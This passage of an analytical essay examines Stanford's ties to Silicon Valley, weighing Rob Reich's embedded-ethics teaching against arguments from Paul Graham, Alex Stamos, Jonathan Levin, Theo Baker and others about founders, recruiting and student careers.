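If Reich is right about honesty, researchers should look for changes in what students notice and care about. Somerset's *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’* summarises the best numbers, which come from an experiment at the University of Toronto by Horton and colleagues (2022). Of 842 students, 217 received ethics modules and nearly all the rest were in a control group. The two groups began with similar scores for interest in ethical issues and confidence in dealing with them. Afterwards, the students who had taken the modules averaged 32.39 and the others 28.21. The gap is about six-tenths of a standard deviation, which is respectable for a few classes, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the students rated themselves, and someone can feel more confident about ethical problems without handling them any better.

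Other evidence is thinner. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that after Harvard's pilot, more than 80 percent of students in every course agreed that the ethics sessions were interesting, which shows that they liked the teaching. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), Kopec and colleagues at Northeastern University examined students' attitudes and called their study "merely an early step".

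None of these researchers measured what students did later at work, and no one seems to have done so for Stanford's course either. Such a study would be difficult because students who choose an ethics course probably differ from those who don't, and few companies would let a researcher watch their engineers make decisions. Reich knows that good intentions can fade. One of his opening slides in 2026 quotes a remark from The New York Times: "Everyone cares about ethics in tech before they get a contract."

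### Ethics or foresight

Alex Stamos, who came to Stanford from Facebook, thinks ethics is the wrong way to frame the problem. He told The Ringer that people in the industry weren't making "straight-up evil" decisions but were failing to foresee the results. Silicon Valley builds products to be used properly, he said, and engineers who don't know how people have abused earlier products can't imagine how someone will abuse the next one. His remedy was a course on past abuses and how companies responded. Vik Pattabi, a student who had switched from mechanical engineering to computer science, had noticed that mechanical engineers constantly hear about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which the wind destroyed in 1940, while his computing classes had no comparable disaster to study.

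Stamos is right about a lot of cases. Facebook's engineers presumably didn't want Russian propagandists to buy their advertisements, and a lecture on moral philosophy wouldn't have warned them. But with the risk scores, a designer who knows exactly how many harmless people her program will mislabel in each group still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Facebook's leaders also had to decide what to do about the warnings they received. In College Board's *Patching the Technology of Democracy*, Sahami cited the internal research that the whistleblower Frances Haugen made public, some of which had reached executives. Students need to learn both to foresee harm and to make these decisions, and Reich and Sahami's case studies already teach some of what Stamos wants.

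### The ties themselves

Reich blames the rewards at Stanford as well as the teaching, but his remedies are mostly about teaching. A student can write an excellent paper on privacy for him and go to the career fair the same week. The course doesn't change who recruits on campus, where Stanford puts its money or which graduates people admire.

Reich has come close to discussing money. In *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, the slides for their final class in March 2026, he and Sahami asked students to think about complicity: where their shirts were made, when they last bought petrol, and where Stanford invests its endowment. Reich also asked whether they would use their time at Stanford to "attain or cement privilege, power, and status". These are good questions, but the one about the endowment was put to undergraduates, who don't manage it.

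Judging by his public statements, Reich has not proposed any limits on the financial ties themselves. He has not called on Stanford to stop investing in its own people's startups, bar professors from buying shares in their students' companies, or stop selling recruiters special access.

He has also worked with investors. He, Sahami and Weinstein ran an evening version of the course for technology workers with Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital firm, and Reid Hoffman was among the guests. Weinstein told Jordan that people who attended could question their employers' choices without fear of retribution, a benefit that a campus course can't offer. In 2019 one of Reich's titles at Stanford carried the names of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his wife Laura. Nothing suggests that this softened his criticism. But Reich has long argued that the public should scrutinize big donors before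 thanking them, and it is fair to apply that rule to a university that names posts after investors.

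## The case for Stanford's ties, and where the two sides part

Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, thinks universities should produce more founders. In *How Universities Should Prepare Founders* (2026), he argues that the hard part of a startup is knowing what to build and being able to build it. He thinks students learn this from subjects like computer science and molecular biology, so he sees no need for courses in entrepreneurship.

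Graham also says that preparing founders is closer to the ideal of liberal education than preparing students for almost any other career. Customers don't care what a founder studied, so a future founder can follow whatever ideas seem powerful. Steve Jobs benefited from calligraphy, and Mark Zuckerberg majored in psychology. Graham would change universities in only two ways, by making students feel that they could start a company and by leaving them time for their own projects. He points out that Microsoft and Facebook both began in the gap Harvard leaves between the end of classes and exams.

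Graham uses "liberal education" to mean the freedom to choose what to study. The older ideal also includes learning to judge what is worth doing, and his founders could skip that part. He advises universities to overlook it when students break rules, because new projects are "often untidy things". That is sensible enough for a student flying a drone out of sight, but it is worse preparation for running a service that millions of people depend on.

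Sridhar (2016), in *Where Stanford meets Silicon Valley*, defended the ties while he was a Stanford student running a charity that gives surplus food to hungry people. He thought critics such as Ken Auletta were blaming campus culture for the effects of worldwide economic forces. He found it natural that the industry attracts ambitious students, since they keep hearing about billion-dollar companies that Stanford alumni founded. He also thought technology was plainly making people better off, for example by bringing good lessons to places that had few.

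Sridhar conceded more than Graham does. He wrote that Kodak had supported more than 100,000 middle-class jobs while Instagram employed fewer than 10,000 people, and that Silicon Valley rarely discussed those who lost out. He suggested that Stanford require every student, including those who never take a technical class, to take courses on the social effects of technology. He also noticed that a student who had just raised venture capital was a bigger campus celebrity than the football team's star running back, so he and Reich agree about whom Stanford admires.

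Reich's co-author Sahami has also defended the ties, telling The Ringer in 2019, "I wouldn't say industry is influencing Stanford." He said the relationship made for more authentic conversations because students could question the people who make the decisions. Their ethics course was about to host speakers from WhatsApp, Facebook and the National Security Agency. Two years later, Times Higher Education's *Stanford students sour on big-tech careers amid ethics concerns* (2021) reported that all three authors had started *System Error* because they feared universities were absorbing the industry's inattention to society's needs instead of resisting it. Sahami and Reich therefore differ in emphasis more than in principle. Students also learn different things from an executive who faces hard questions in an ethics class and a celebrity who drops in on introductory programming.

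Jonathan Levin, an economist who became Stanford's president in 2024, makes the economic case. At a conference in February 2025, he pointed out that alumni had founded Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanford University, *At SIEPR Economic Summit, Jonathan Levin discusses impact of Stanford research*, 2025). He added that the ideas behind today's AI models came from academic research. In *Remarks by Stanford President Jonathan Levin at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), he borrowed a comparison from the economist Paul Romer, in which university research stocks the kitchen shelves and companies cook with the ingredients.

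This is a strong argument for public research funding, which Levin was trying to protect, but a weaker defence of the career fair, since a university could keep producing research without selling recruiters special access to its students. Levin does take some of the criticism seriously, listing "careerism" among the concerns that demand attention. But loosening the ties may be getting harder. He said research money from outside the federal government had risen by nearly 50 percent and might overtake federal grants in 2026, though he didn't say how much of it came from companies.

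Investors can also help students without connections. Rana el Kaliouby, who started a company out of MIT and now looks for founders on campuses, described her own experience on Masters of Scale's *Stanford’s Silicon Valley pipeline, investigated*. Nobody in her family had started a company, but at MIT she quickly met founders, mentors and investors. Students with wealthy relatives can find money anyway, so keeping investors off campus would most hurt people like her.

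### Do students arrive wanting to be founders?

Harvard alumni apply to Y Combinator at about twice the rate of Yale and Princeton alumni, according to Graham. He presumes that the students are much alike and attributes the difference to custom, because younger students at Harvard see older ones start companies and realise that they could do it too. This is evidence against Sridhar's view that worldwide forces explain why Stanford students start companies, since those forces should make students at all elite universities equally keen.

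Graham means this as encouragement to Yale and Princeton, but it also supports Reich's premise that a university's culture shapes what its students do with their lives. If culture can double the number of would-be founders, it might also produce more civic technologists. The evidence is thin, though, because Graham gives only the ratio, and Harvard's alumni include graduates of a large business school, which Princeton doesn't have. Some teenagers who already want to start a company may also choose Harvard because Zuckerberg and Bill Gates went there.

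The Stanford Daily's comparison with the University of California, Berkeley, helps to rule out location as another explanation. In *Comparing Stanford and Cal's startup communities*, Abigail Chan (2026) used figures from PitchBook, a company that tracks investment in startups. Since 2015, PitchBook had counted 2,380 founders with Berkeley undergraduate degrees and 1,997 with Stanford ones. That is 72 founders for every 1,000 undergraduates enrolled in fall 2025 at Berkeley, and 274 at Stanford.

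The 27 percent figure overstates the share of Stanford undergraduates who become founders, because it divides about a decade of founders by the students enrolled in a single autumn. Stanford awards roughly 18,000 bachelor's degrees in ten years, which makes one founder for every nine degrees, and some of those founders may have graduated long before 2015. The gap between the two universities is more reliable, because the method was the same for both. Relative to its size, Stanford has nearly four times as many founders, although both universities are close to the same investors. But Stanford accepts fewer than 4 percent of applicants, and it may pick more people who were going to start companies anyway.

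Undergraduate life can't explain most of Stanford's founders. PitchBook counts 5,508 founders with Stanford graduate degrees, many of whom will have been undergraduates elsewhere. The business school's *Employment Outcomes* reports that 16 percent of the MBA class of 2025 started their own ventures.

Students' accounts suggest that Stanford gives direction to ambition they already had. Noah Weiss, who helps run a startup bootcamp there, told the Daily that he "knew nothing about startups" when he got in. Clubs introduced him to people who did, and he is now building a robotics company. Keven Pi had wanted to make a big impact since he was young and thought about working for the Red Cross, according to Abigail Chan's *Three students reflect on decisions to leave Stanford* (2026). He is about to take leave to run a company that digitises hospitals and clinics in East Africa.

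Turner Van Slyke, a Stanford student who campaigns for changes at elite universities, thinks the direction is usually bad. In *It's time to end Stanford's career funnel*, Van Slyke (2026) recalls going to his first career fair hoping to solve big problems. He found technology companies, defence contractors and consultants, with one public service representative in a far corner. He draws on a 2015 study in which sociologists at the University of California, San Diego, interviewed Stanford and Harvard students. In his summary, students arrive with grand plans and little information about jobs, then learn from recruiters, university offices and one another which careers count as prestigious.

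Unlike Reich, Van Slyke objects to the fees themselves. He reports that the Computer Forum now charges companies a basic fee of $27,000 a year, and that the general careers office sells partnerships for up to $15,000 because it has to raise much of its own budget. He is as unhappy about finance and consulting as about technology. Harvard has the same problem, though it is not near Silicon Valley. The Harvard Crimson's *The Graduating* put finance at 21 percent, technology at 18 and consulting at 14 for the class of 2025.

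Stanford could find out how much it changes students' career plans by asking about them when students accept a place and again when they graduate, and by asking the same questions of people it admitted who went elsewhere. If the two groups wanted the same careers at 18 and different ones at 22, Stanford or its surroundings probably made the difference.

### Investors and first-year students

Theo Baker describes a more deliberate kind of influence. As a first-year student, he reported on flawed research papers co-authored by Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who resigned in 2023. For his book, *How to Rule the World* (2026), he interviewed more than 250 people, including three Stanford presidents, according to Axios' *Exposé by college senior Theo Baker will go inside Stanford* (2025).

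Baker told Bateman that venture capital firms pay older students to scout for promising first-years, and that some firms fund only students in their first two years. Investors give a few students "pre-idea funding", money for a company they haven't thought of yet. Students get in by referral, and some insiders think less of anyone who joins the official entrepreneurship clubs. The book is named after an unofficial seminar in which a Silicon Valley chief executive teaches 12 students a year how to "extract value from people", as students described it to Baker. He interviewed seven of them.

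Facebook's first funding was a cheque for $15,000, and The American Scholar's *Inside Man* quotes Baker as saying that Stanford clubs now spend twice that on a party. One entrepreneur told him that "Stanford is an incubator with dorms", according to Axios' *Bonfire of the VCs* (2026).

In Commonweal's *The Real Scandal*, William Chace writes that the scouts operate inside Stanford but beyond its control. That is only partly right, because Baker says some investors teach there, and the university decides who teaches. Stanford is open about at least one of these appointments. *Nurturing Talent and Integrity*, on the website of STVP, Stanford's engineering entrepreneurship centre, profiles Ann Miura-Ko, a venture capitalist who co-teaches one of the centre's programmes and talks about the value of integrity.

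Baker's main charge is dishonesty. He says he watched a friend fake a product demonstration and become a Silicon Valley celebrity for technology she didn't have. When he helped run a student hackathon with hundreds of thousands of dollars from sponsors and no oversight, a colleague called the results "just a little bit of fraud". Condoleezza Rice, a former Stanford provost, gave him the university's best answer. By his paraphrase, she said that a place that encourages risk-taking will end up with some bad actors.

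Reich's complaint would stand even if everyone at Stanford were honest, because a sincere founder can make choices for the public as easily as a dishonest one. Baker told el Kaliouby that investing in a student's company isn't evil. He mainly wants Stanford to be open about what goes wrong, which would resolve much of his criticism but very little of Reich's.

It is hard to tell how far Baker's findings apply beyond the students he wrote about, and he says the inner group is very small. Bronzini-Vender (2026), in *Fear and Loathing in Palo Alto*, admires the investigation but thinks Baker's disdain for "tech bros" blinds him. Baker has also cited a campus survey in which 49 percent of 849 computer science majors said they would rather cheat on an exam than fail it. That is alarming, but without figures for students in other majors, nobody can attribute it to Silicon Valley. Stanford could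 learn more from an anonymous survey asking every student whether an investor had offered them money, and in which year.

### Are customers good judges?

Graham writes that startups "succeed or fail based on how much customers like the product". A founder who has to win customers must at least find out what other people want. Customers are also often good judges of a product. Pi says his company's software is running at about 300 clinics, and if the clinics keep using it, that will be better evidence of its worth than a professor's opinion.

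Customers are worse judges of a product when it harms other people. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, and a false story that spreads there can affect voters who have never opened an account. Sridhar's example has the same problem, because people who liked sharing photographs on their phones got what they wanted, while the workers at Kodak had no say.

Investors can also fund a company for years before customers have any say. Baker's example is SSI, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Investors valued it at $32 billion when it had published a 300-word statement but had not released a product. Baker also says the founders of Reddit, an early Y Combinator company, admitted faking their user data at the start. People join a discussion site partly because others seem to be there already, so fake users distort the choice Graham relies on.

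Levin doesn't seem to think the market is enough either. At a November 2026 panel, he said that the most advanced AI models let users do harm as well as good, and that companies have a financial incentive to race to develop them before going public (Kawooya, 2026, *Levin, AI experts weigh perils and promise of emerging tech*). Asked about Stanford's responsibility for the leaders it produces, he said he hoped graduates would think about the people their decisions affect.

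Experiments could settle part of this. Researchers could pay a random group of people to give up a product for a few months, then compare them and the people around them with those who kept it. Experiments can't determine how much a customer's gain should count against a bystander's loss. Reich thinks citizens should decide that through their governments, and Graham's essay about preparing founders doesn't address it.

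### Inside the companies or outside them

Students often asked Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, whether they should work at Facebook or Google. He told The Ringer that he advised them to take jobs there because of the companies' problems. He said that someone who wants communication technology to be compatible with democracy should work where the problems are, and that staying away from the companies that could solve them "does not make things better".

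Nichelle Hall turned down Google and took a job in trust and safety at Medium, a publishing site. But she defended classmates who joined large tech companies, arguing that people who care about social effects will do a better job there than people who don't.

Reich puts less faith in insiders. He told Times Higher Education in 2021 that the ethics course was meant partly to challenge the idea that only insiders have the clout to fight the industry's antisocial attitudes. He expected a decade or two of "pushing some of these decisions outside of companies".

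Stamos's own career supports both views. He led Facebook's investigation into Russian interference, which an outsider could hardly have done, but it brought him into conflict with the company's executives. Timnit Gebru, a Stanford graduate who studied bias in algorithms, criticised Google's record from the inside until the company forced her out in 2020. Such cases probably make trying to change a company from within look more hopeless than it is, because newspapers don't report it when an engineer quietly talks her manager out of a bad feature.

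A graduate can follow both men's advice by working on safety at Google and voting for stricter laws. She may also be more useful to a regulator later, because she will know how the company works. But Reich is right about decisions that would cost a company a lot of money, since an employee can't overrule her employer the way a law can. Researchers would need a record of the objections that staff raised at several companies, and what happened to each, to judge how much insiders achieve. Lawsuits and whistleblowers have made parts of this record public, mostly from cases that went wrong.

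### Did the techlash change where students went?

In the same 2021 interview, Reich said students' view of the industry had sharply reversed. A few years earlier, someone with a job at Facebook "went home for Thanksgiving" and proudly told everyone. Now he thought concern about such companies was broad and genuine, though he agreed it was hard to measure. Hannah Mieczkowski, a doctoral student who helped teach the ethics course, had declined an interview at Google over its treatment of Gebru. She said basically everyone she talked to in the 250-student class was thinking critically about such choices, though these students had chosen to take a class on ethics.

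Google had said in 2019 that it had seen no fall in recruits from Stanford. The two statements were made two years apart, but both could be true even of the same year, because a popular employer can fill its jobs while more people turn it down. A student can also disapprove of Facebook and still need the salary. The Ringer reported that international students had to worry about work visas and that some students on financial aid had families to support. Jason He, a master's student, said a six-figure offer was "pretty hard for students to turn down".

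The later figures don't show a turn away from the industry. Van Slyke, citing a Stanford Daily survey, says that more than half of recent graduates in 2021 went into technology, finance or consulting. Reich described the reversal that same year. At the business school, technology was among the top sectors for the class of 2025, and hiring by AI organisations surged. Of the 71 seniors The Stanford Daily surveyed in 2026, 35 were going on to further study and 19 to full-time work, but 19 people are too few to represent a class of about 1,800.

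Computer science degrees fell in 2026, as Bensen reported, but by then worry about jobs had given students a more practical reason to avoid the subject. That worry was so widespread that a post on X claiming that only 5.8 percent of Stanford's computer science class of 2026 had found work went viral. The American Bazaar reported that the number appeared to be invented and that Stanford publishes no such figure for the subject.

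Stanford students still protest. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke at the university's graduation ceremony in June 2026, some students walked out over the company's ties to Israel and to US immigration enforcement, according to Kayla Chan (2026), in *Google CEO addresses graduates amid student walkout*. The walkout isn't evidence of where those students, or the ones who stayed, went to work.

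Stanford has shown that it can collect the missing data. *Stanford Destinations* covered the class of 2014 with a response rate of 95 percent. It found that 48 percent had full-time jobs and 23 percent were continuing their education, and it broke the jobs down by sector. The same survey for every class since then, with employers named, would show whether fewer graduates went to Facebook or Google after 2018. Stanford would also have to ask graduates which offers they had turned down, because hiring totals alone can't show whether their attitudes changed.
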